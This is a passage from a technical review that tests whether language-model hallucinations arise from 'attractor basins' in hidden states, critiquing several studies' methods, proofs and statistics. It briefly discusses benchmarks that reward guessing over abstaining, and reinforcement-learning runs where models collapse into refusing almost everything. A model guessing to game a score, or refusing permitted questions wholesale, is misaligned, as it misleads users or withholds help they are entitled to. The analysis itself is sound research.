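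A direct test would use the theory's reference state and check whether the model's internal states move closer to it across layers for false answers than for true ones. It would also check whether the internal states for false answers to unrelated questions become alike. Cheang and colleagues classed some errors as associated with the subject of the question. The internal states for these errors were no more alike than those for correct answers, so they had not collapsed to a common state. Those for the other errors, which were easier to tell from correct answers, might have collapsed to one.

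### Clues in the wording

The best scores come from early layers. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-1B reached 1.000 at layer 1, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached it at layer 3. On HaluEval QA, both small Llama models did best at layer 3. Separation produced by contraction over a block of layers should build up gradually, so a perfect score after one layer suggests that the texts themselves were different.

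Answer length is a likely confound in HaluEval QA. Every question in the dataset comes with a ready-made right answer and a ready-made hallucinated one, as *CHORD* (2026) describes. Cherukuri and Varshney say they used hidden states from text generation, but their prompt for this dataset has a slot for the answer and their labels come from the dataset. If the models read the ready-made answers, length alone could separate the right ones from the false ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the false answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14. A rule that rejects any answer of 25 characters or more would correctly classify about 90% of the right answers and 95% of the false ones.

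The wording of the answers could also explain the high variance ratio. Short correct answers often end in a name, which varies from answer to answer. Longer false answers are probably full sentences, most of which end in a full stop. Since the experiments used the final token's hidden state, the states for false answers would cluster tightly even if the model had not collapsed to a default state.

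Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a hallucination score based only on the words in the answers. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, about the same as that of the hidden-state distances in the small Llama and Qwen models, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They also tested their own hidden-state classifier with Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself.

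Using answers that the model writes itself doesn't completely remove the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers still tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do.

Hidden states still seem to carry some information of their own. On HaluBench, a dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as free of ready-made answers, trained classifiers scored an average of about 0.88 across 12 models. But on RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, the same classifiers did no better than chance.

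Wording can't explain everything in Cherukuri and Varshney's results, because the same clues in the wording should have helped Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval QA, where its best score was 0.571, at layer 0. The runs with larger models may have differed from the others in more than size.

### Steering towards the basin

Cherukuri and Varshney also tried to show that the basin causes hallucination. They moved the hidden state for a true answer, h, part of the way to the hallucinated centre, m:

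new state = (1 − a)h + am

Increasing *a* from 0 to 1 raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than moving the state in a random direction did. A repeat of the test added the shift while the model was generating text, so that it would affect later layers and tokens.

The evaluation is weak because the generation test used only five prompts and the probability of hallucination came from a classifier trained to separate the same two groups of hidden states. Suppose the classifier uses a single number that averages 0 for true answers and 10 for false ones, with a boundary at 5. Moving a true answer 60% of the way toward the false average takes it from 0 to 6, so the classifier labels it a hallucination whatever the model writes. A random direction crosses the boundary less often, so comparing against one doesn't rule out this problem. Someone would have to check whether the generated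 sentences became false.

The same problem affects the proposed remedy, which pushes hidden states away from the hallucinated centre, more strongly when they look risky. It lowered the classifier's probability of hallucination, but that doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

Even a successful push would not demonstrate an attractor, because it could mean only that one direction in the hidden states affects truthfulness. To pass the displacement test for attractors, a state pushed partway would have to move the rest of the way without further pushing.

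As further evidence for trapping, Cherukuri and Varshney measure how often states escape after entering the basin. They do this for one model on one dataset, at a single layer during text generation. The trapping theorem is about movement between layers, so this measurement doesn't test it.

### Errors in the proofs

One lemma is supposed to show that true answers rarely enter the basin. According to the lemma, if true answers are on average at least D from the centre, the share within a smaller distance r is at most r/D. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, but not how often it can be much smaller.

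The lemma fails if 99 of 100 true answers are exactly at the centre and the last one is 1,000 away. The average distance is then 10, so according to the lemma at most 10% of the answers can be within 1 of the centre, but 99% are.

Adding a maximum distance M repairs the lemma and changes the limit to (M − D)/(M − r). The repaired lemma is true but does little to limit how many true answers fall in the basin. With D = 10, r = 1 and M = 20, up to 53% of them could still be there.

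The proof that basins form in a transformer has a more serious fault. It assumes that each layer adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network to the hidden state and then normalises the sum. The contraction factor is then

α = L × (1 + A + F)

where L, A and F are the most that normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network can stretch a small difference. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that L is below 1 and conclude that α can be made smaller than 1 too. That doesn't follow. If L is 0.9 and A and F are both 0.5, α is 1.8.

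The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested don't normalise the running sum. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have replaced that design. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe Llama 3 as normalising only the input to each part of a layer, and Gemma 2 as normalising both the input and the output. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) specifies input normalisation, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the equations for this family, in which each part's output is added directly to the running sum.

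If the sum isn't normalised, L drops out and the formula becomes 1 + A + F, which is never below 1. The proof therefore can't establish contraction in these models. Contraction is still possible, because attention or the feed-forward network could pull states together, but showing this would require measurements.

The proof also requires attention to spread almost evenly over the text, so that it adds little specific information. This condition conflicts with the paper's claim elsewhere that contraction is linked to concentrated attention and does not occur when attention spreads broadly.

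### Many concepts instead of one default

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found plenty of structure in the hidden states for meaningless input. These states should contain little structure if uninformative input led to a single default state. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

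The researchers began with CLIP, a transformer that matches images to captions. They gave it 1.3 million images of random noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. They identified what each direction learned by the autoencoders represented by finding the real photographs that activated it most. Many directions corresponded to a coherent theme, such as bookshelves at layer 9 or sharks at layer 11. Some also affected the model's output. Adding one of these directions to the hidden states of 32 unrelated images changed the model's top label to the matching concept every time.

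For text, they shuffled the words given to a small language model, Pythia-160M, and counted how many concepts were active. The number rose as the text became more scrambled, with the largest increase at layer 9:

| Text | Active concepts at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 67.6 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71.4 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 6 words | 91.5 |
| Shuffled word by word | 149.0 |

By the last layer, the difference had shrunk to 11.0 concepts for normal text and 14.9 for fully shuffled text.

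These results are evidence against an empty default state, but they don't rule out one that different shuffled texts share. The count doesn't show which concepts are active, and every shuffled text might activate mostly the same 149 concepts. The autoencoders were also trained on normal text, so they might need more directions to describe an unfamiliar hidden state even if the model was not using more concepts. Suresh and colleagues do agree with Cherukuri and Varshney that an input with less information has less control over the hidden state.

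To look for a link to hallucination, the researchers then had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles and used a separate model to score each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The concepts active at layer 11 while Gemma processed the article predicted 27% of the variation in these scores, and predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above or below the median. Concepts at layer 18 did not predict the scores above chance.

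Part of the risk could therefore be detected before the model began writing. Summarisation was also the task where distance from a centre was worst at separating true from false output. The studies used different models and data, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that specific directions in the hidden state may be more informative than closeness to one point.

To test cause and effect, Suresh and colleagues switched off the ten concepts most closely linked to hallucination, out of 16,384. Among the 252 worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one case, the original summary of an article about care for older people in Wales included an invented completion date for a review, and the new summary left it out. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to those ten concepts, because almost any change to the worst summaries is likely to improve their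 average. Switching off ten random concepts would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

### Distance from a truth centre

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as leaving an attractor at the truth rather than falling into one. They used Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions. The "truth attractor" is the average of the autoencoder's output for true answers, and a state's "energy" is its squared distance from that average.

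In the first 23 layers, true and false answers had about the same energy. The gap then widened quickly, from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, and stayed large through the last layer. Chen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing.

This energy is a distance, not an energy function in the sense of memory-network theory, and nothing shows that the model's layers reduce it. The paper also doesn't test whether states near the average return to it after being pushed away, so "attractor" is only a label for the average.

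The average of a group is also, by definition, the point with the smallest mean squared distance from its members. The energy gap between false and true answers works out as

gap = variance of false answers − variance of true answers + (distance between the two averages)²

A positive gap therefore means only that the false answers are more spread out than the true ones, or that the two averages are far enough apart. If false answers were tightly packed, as Cherukuri and Varshney propose, the gap could be negative. For example, if the variances were 10 for true answers and 2 for false ones, and the averages were 2 apart, the gap would be 2 − 10 + 4 = −4. Chen and colleagues' positive gap is closer to the missing-basin account, in which false answers lie far from any centre.

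The jump between layers 23 and 35 is probably more than a side effect of hidden states growing with depth. Squared distances grow when the states do, but Kim and colleagues found that variance rises roughly linearly in models with Gemma 2's type of normalisation. That would account for about a 1.5-fold increase over these layers, while the gap grew 21-fold. True and false answers do separate in the later layers of this model, though the change could look sharp partly because a different autoencoder was used at each layer.

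Chen and colleagues also built a detector by training a classifier on the 100 directions in layers 23 to 35 that most favoured the wrong answer's token over the right one's. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval and 0.80 on TriviaQA, which was not used in training. They labelled the model's own answers and balanced their length, which should reduce the problem of clues in the wording.

The energy landscape contributes little to the detector's success. On TriviaQA, random directions from all layers gave an AUROC of 0.63, and restricting them to the layers chosen by energy raised it only to 0.64. Choosing directions from all layers by their effect on the answer gave 0.78. The choice of layers mattered more on HaluEval, where it raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93 when directions were chosen by their effect on the answer.

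Some of these directions corresponded to specific kinds of error. One was most active when the model wrongly gave 1993 as a year, and the ten examples that activated it most strongly were all hallucinations. Another was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, which looks like one stored fact displacing another. The 1993 errors resemble a default answer to one kind of question, and the model can produce such an answer without its whole hidden state collapsing.

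## Once a false answer has begun, is the model held to it?

A language model rarely takes back a false answer without help, but the text it has already written explains this at least as well as an attractor. The main case for an attractor comes from Akarlar's April 2026 study, which describes a false answer as a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The study shows that one random draw can decide whether an answer is true, but its evidence for the basin is much weaker.

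### One prompt, two answers

Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7, then used a word-matching test to sort them into correct, false and other. Akarlar calls a prompt bifurcating if at least two of its continuations were correct and at least two were false, and 27 prompts were. All continuations of a prompt start from identical hidden states, so differences between prompts can't explain why some continuations are correct and others false.

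Most of the prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," bifurcated, but only 8 of the 22 prompts about fictitious things did. None of those 8 was about the Treaty of Borgovia, so this method provides no evidence about it.

In the prompt about Myanmar's capital, the first random draw picks the start of a city's name. One correct run continued "Naypyidaw. It was built from scratch in", and one false run continued "Yangon. It is the largest city in Myanmar". In the false run, the model named the wrong city and then described that city accurately.

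Akarlar measured when correct and false runs diverge by comparing their next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was 0 before the first token was sampled and above 0.5 immediately afterward in 23 of 25 prompts. Neither result is much evidence that the model is committed to its answer. The zero is guaranteed because the runs are still identical then. The jump would also appear between two groups of correct runs that started with different words, a comparison Akarlar did not make.

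Other studies found that an answer can go wrong later. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then sampled new continuations from each token of its answer. For one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when a false answer, Mia Sara, suddenly became more likely. Yeom and colleagues found some wrong short answers where the right answer also had substantial probability. About 80% of these wrong answers began with a correct first token, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

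### How much the prompt decides

Akarlar also tested whether the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts how often the model will hallucinate. A linear model predicted each prompt's hallucination rate after training on the other prompts, and at layer 15 its predictions correlated with the actual rates at r = 0.776. Akarlar concludes that the prompt selects a basin before the answer begins.

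The prediction from the hidden state mostly reflects the prompt's category. Within categories, the correlation was −0.05 for fictitious things, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual questions, none of them statistically significant. The average hallucination rate was 89% for fictitious things and 23% for factual questions. In the published counts, the average rate of the other prompts in the same category predicts a prompt's rate with a correlation of about 0.84, so the category alone predicts better than the hidden state does.

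### Swapping hidden states between runs

The central experiment uses activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another. Akarlar saved the hidden states from correct and false runs of the same prompt, swapped one into the other run at a single layer and token, and let the model continue. The layer-by-layer test patched the state just after the first generated token. At each of the 28 layers, it ran three trials on each of eight bifurcating prompts, for 24 trials per layer.

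Putting a state from a false run into a correct run made the answer false in 87.5% of trials at the best layer, layer 20. Putting a state from a correct run into a false run made the answer correct in only 33.3% of trials at the best layer, layer 24. Three controls gave lower correction rates:

- 12.5% with a state from a correct run of a different prompt
- 12.5% with a state from another false run of the same prompt
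- 10.4% when the model simply answered the prompt again with no patch

Patching four consecutive tokens at layer 20, rather than one, raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a single perturbation can move a model into the false basin, but that moving it out takes sustained intervention.

### Are there two unequal basins?

The comparison behind this conclusion uses the wrong baseline. Even the least effective layer corrupted 54.2% of correct runs, and Akarlar compares this with the 10.4% rate of correct answers without a patch, a fifth as high. But corruption produces false answers, so the 54.2% should be compared with how often a correct run turns false without a patch. Akarlar doesn't report that rate, and all three controls are for correction.

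The missing baseline matters because the model answered these eight prompts correctly only about a tenth of the time. If a patch merely disrupts a run enough to make the model generate its answer again, most of the new answers will be false. For the Myanmar prompt, starting over would "corrupt" 85% of correct runs and "correct" 15% of false ones, even if there were no attractor basin.

Taken over all 28 layers, the results of the 672 trials in each direction look very much like starting over:

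| Run before the patch | Ends correct | Ends false | Ends as other |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, given a correct state | 107 (15.9%) | 452 (67.3%) | 113 (16.8%) |
| Correct, given a false state | 105 (15.6%) | 457 (68.0%) | 110 (16.4%) |

The two rows are almost identical, so the outcome did not depend on how the run began or which state was inserted. If false runs were trapped, they should have stayed false more often than correct runs turned false, and if the inserted state decided the answer, false runs given a correct state should mostly have become correct. Likewise, in the control that put one false state into another false run, 12.5% of the answers were correct, about the same as when the model answered the prompt afresh. A program that accidentally redrew the first token before each patch would produce these results too.

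The peaks at layers 20 and 24 could easily be luck. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16% and the trials were independent, the best of 28 layers would reach 33.3% or more about 55% of the time. Similarly, if every layer had a true corruption rate of 68%, the best would reach 87.5% or more about 54% of the time. Comparing the 33.3% correction rate with the unpatched rate gives a p-value of 0.025, but multiplying by 28, the number of layers, raises it to 0.7. Akarlar did not correct for multiple tests, calls the best-layer results exploratory, and recommends repeating the experiment with at least 100 trials per condition.

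The paper also gives four different correction rates for what appears to be the same condition, a patch at layer 20 just after the first token: 12.5% in the test of longer patches, 20.8% in the comparison of layers, 29.2% in the comparison of tokens and 33.3% in the table of controls. The last may be a labelling error, since it matches the rate for layer 24. With 24 trials, these rates are 3, 5, 7 and 8 successes, and chance could produce that spread.

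Whether longer patches work better depends on which figure they are compared with. Patching for four tokens gave a correction rate of 33.3%, which is much higher than 12.5% but only slightly higher than 29.2%. Longer patches also increased corruption from 58.3% to 75.0%. That 17-point rise is close to the 21-point rise in correction measured from 12.5%, so there is little sign that correction depends more on sustained patching than corruption does.

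Even a reliable asymmetry between the two directions would not establish that the basins are unequal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that breaking a behaviour and restoring it are different tests. Their example is a circuit that needs both of its parts to work. Damaging either part breaks the circuit, but if both are damaged, repairing only one does not restore it. An answer such as "Naypyidaw" is similar because it spans several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

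Akarlar's preliminary work comes closer to the displacement test for attractors, which checks whether a state returns after a push. Akarlar found a direction in the hidden states that indicated hallucination and removed it while the model was writing. The signal came back within two or three steps, as it would with an attractor. But the false words were still in the text, and the model could have rebuilt the signal from them.

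### Continuing from what is already written

The simpler explanation is that a model writes what is likely to follow the text so far, including any errors it has already made. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called Yangon", a sentence about Yangon is far more likely than a retraction, since few documents contain the wrong city followed immediately by a correction. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the false words strengthen the association with further text that fits them.

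In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether 9,677 is prime. Both models said "Yes" or "No" in the first token more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 was not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685.

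In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across all the tests, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore often reject a claim they had made to support an earlier answer once that answer was no longer in the text.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly improved their accuracy, but an early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

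In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They changed only the text, rewriting the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

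That experiment didn't alter hidden states directly, so wrong text is enough to cause further errors. The experiment also suggests that written reasoning helped because it didn't refer back to the models' earlier answers, which made each turn closer to a fresh start.

In long factual answers, a model is more likely to make an unsupported claim after it has already made one, but it doesn't have to keep making them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. Those following an unsupported claim were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, 74% of claims were unsupported in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying 29% by 1.71 gives about 50%, so even in the larger model,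 about half of the claims that followed an unsupported one were supported.

Chakrabarti also intervened after the first unsupported claim. A stronger model scored the candidates for the next token, and the program lowered the probability of those where the disagreement between the two models was unusual. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. When the program intervened only between the first and second unsupported claims, leaving the first in the text, it still prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This shows that a false claim in the text need not determine what follows, but not that a model could recover alone, since the stronger model contributed information of its own.

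### How often models recover

The best evidence that models stick to their errors comes from a larger version of same-prompt sampling. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models attempt maths problems eight times each and kept the problems they solved only sometimes. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first error in each attempt.

| Model | Correct answers in all attempts | Correct answers after an error |
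|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 9% |
| Phi-4 | 60% | 8% |

The models could solve these problems, but they rarely recovered after making an error. This supports the commitment claim as a description of what models do. It doesn't show that anything pulls them back towards the error, because a wrong subtotal stays wrong unless the model checks it. The models had little reason to check, since the confidence they wrote down after every step averaged at least 95% at the step containing the first error.

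Theron then changed the written confidence at that step. Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of corrected answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The same sign of doubt after a correct step lowered the share of solved problems by up to 23 points. A few characters could therefore move a model away from a correct answer as well as a false one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that false answers sit in deep basins and true answers in shallow ones.

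It also matters whose error it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and defined a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a fall from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

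Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most of the ordinary instruction examples Tsui examined contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of the reasoning-model examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), however, found that training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

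Reasoning models recover from planted errors much more often than other models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a school maths problem, altering a step and letting them continue. Three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters then reached the right answer 9% to 12% of the time, compared with about 90% without the alteration. Two models with about 70 billion parameters reached it 42% to 43% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached it 89% of the time, only 7 points below its usual score. If false paths have basins, these results mean their depth depends heavily on model size and training.

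Planted errors probably make recovery look easier than it is. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of three smaller R1 models. On school maths problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning never corrected the mistake. When the models' reasoning went wrong by itself, only 7% to 11% of the final answers were right. Part of this gap arises because models make natural errors more often on problems that are hard for them. Tsui similarly found that models caught only 4% to 11% of their own natural errors when the errors were presented as someone else's.

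Nearly all of these recovery tests use maths, where a model can redo the calculation. It can't work out the terms of a treaty that way, so recovering from a made-up fact may depend more on whether the model can detect that it lacks the information.

### Separating the two explanations

In an ordinary run, the text completely determines the hidden states, so observing more runs can't show whether the model continues an answer because of the text already written or because of a separate pull in the states. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the text or the states while keeping the other fixed.

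Akarlar's experiment could be repeated with prompts that lean in different directions. The predictions below use the published counts and assume that a patch makes the model choose again:

| Prompt | Correct and false runs | Correct runs that turn false | False runs that turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Myanmar | 3 and 17 | 85% | 15% |
| Amazon in Europe | 10 and 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Tokyo as capital of China | 15 and 5 | 25% | 75% |

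If false answers have deeper basins, corruption should be easier than correction even for the Amazon prompt, and perhaps for the Tokyo prompt too. The experiment would also need the missing baseline. Researchers could copy each run up to the point of the patch and continue it many times without patching, then do the same with patches between two correct runs.

A second experiment could correct the name after the model has processed the words that follow it. Researchers would force the same neutral words, such as "and it is a city that", after both "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw". They would then change "Yangon" to "Naypyidaw" in the false run but keep the hidden states already computed for the neutral words. If the written name controls the answer, the model should describe Naypyidaw. If it still describes Yangon, the later hidden states are carrying the false answer forward.

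States can carry information forward without attraction, so the last step would be to push those states slightly and give the pushed and unpushed runs identical words. An attractor should shrink the distance between the two runs, and if the false basin is deeper than the true one, it should take a larger push to leave it. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) already uses part of this method. It forces a right and a wrong answer to the same question and follows the hidden states through the layers. In three models the two paths turned in different directions, but in Qwen2 1.5B, an earlier relative of Akarlar's model, they did not. Two paths can separate even if neither pulls a displaced state back, so the push would still be necessary.

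## Can the same errors be explained without attractors?

Much of this behaviour can be explained without attractors. Statistics can explain why training produces models that guess. Circuits inside a model can explain whether it answers or refuses, and pushing its hidden states in certain directions can change the outcome. These explanations only partly compete with an attractor account, because none of them explains in detail how a model produces one particular date for the Treaty of Borgovia.

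### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If the test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones, then

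model's error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no task) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of real text.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so there is one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes its error rate on the test 50%. By the formula, it must then be wrong at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time when it states the birthday. A random guess is wrong 364/365 of the time, which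 is also 99.7%.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because that phrase is rare in real text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining drives δ towards zero, since a model with a larger δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

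### Facts that appear only once

The argument gives a specific error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text has ten statements about birthdays: four about Albert Einstein's, four about Marie Curie's and one each about two other people's. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%.

This share is also an estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may have memorised both single statements, but they still indicate how many other people are missing. A guess at a missing person's birthday is nearly always wrong, so a calibrated model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

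The theorem itself makes allowances for chance. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If s is 20% and δ is zero, a million statements guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee about 18%. Ten statements guarantee nothing.

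*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, more novelty in the training set led to more hallucination, as predicted. *Innovation* (2026) extends the theory by proving that if the training text is missing even one fact, a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it has never seen, and a fixed fraction of that probability will very likely fall on false ones.

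This explanation fits errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The explanation fits the errors in *The Alignment Paradox* less well, because there models often repeated the same invented name with high confidence after post-training.

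A shortage of memory could explain some confident errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a network trained to tell facts from non-facts, with as many parameters as facts (15,145). It gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Putting more weight on facts during training raised the network's confidence in them, but also moved more non-facts into the same high-confidence region. This explanation doesn't require that region to be a basin of attraction.

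### Why models keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

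One proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is exactly 90% confident can then expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from "I don't know", so it should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

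Experiments with reinforcement learning confirm that scoring affects how often a model refuses to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When refusals and false answers both scored −1, training did not favor refusing, and refusals soon fell to nearly zero. When refusals scored 0 instead, the model kept refusing some of the time.

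Rewarding refusals more than wrong answers can also make a model refuse almost everything early in training. *KARL* (2026) found this with fixed scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, refusing always scores higher. Once every answer in the group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Here the model gets stuck during training, which is different from getting stuck in a hidden state while answering.

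The statistical account mostly operates at a different level from an attractor account, because its theorems don't depend on how a model works inside. They would apply to a model that recalled facts through attractors and also to one that used a lookup table. They predict how often a model will be wrong, but not which wrong answer it will give.

These explanations also don't cover every example. The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that each question has a right answer, but the question about the Treaty of Borgovia has none. Myanmar's capital almost certainly appears more than once in the training data. Yangon used to be the capital, so older text is a more likely source of that error.

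### Circuits that recognise names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what inside a model determines whether it answers or refuses. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search the hidden states for directions that were active for known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

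The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on known names, and another was active on unknown names, including a made-up player called Wilson Brown and altered titles such as "20 Angry Men".

On 100 questions about unknown names, pushing the hidden state along the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

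Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Attention heads in later layers normally copy facts from a name to the end of the question. When the researchers pushed the model along the "unknown" direction, these heads attended less to the name, even if the model could normally recall facts about it. They found the directions in the model before post-training, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training probably used an existing signal.

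According to Kazei, Lindsey and others confirmed in 2025 the role of known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to refuse are active by default for any question, and features for familiar names switch them off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an unfamiliar name) plays, the model answered that it could find no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

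The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't recall a paper. Suppressing those features strongly enough produced a refusal. This explains why a model might invent facts about a familiar subject but decline to answer questions about an obscure one.

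### Problems with the circuit account

These experiments changed the hidden state by large amounts. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state, so their results show that the directions can affect the model's behavior, but not how much they affect it in ordinary use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

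Recognising an unknown name also doesn't always lead to a refusal. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar signal in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. It separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering the model along it had no effect on refusals. Switching off 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero.

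*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated fake names from real ones but made refusal words less likely. For "Capital of Norlandia?", the top prediction at layer 25 was "Nor", with about 99% probability, as the model was about to repeat the invented name.

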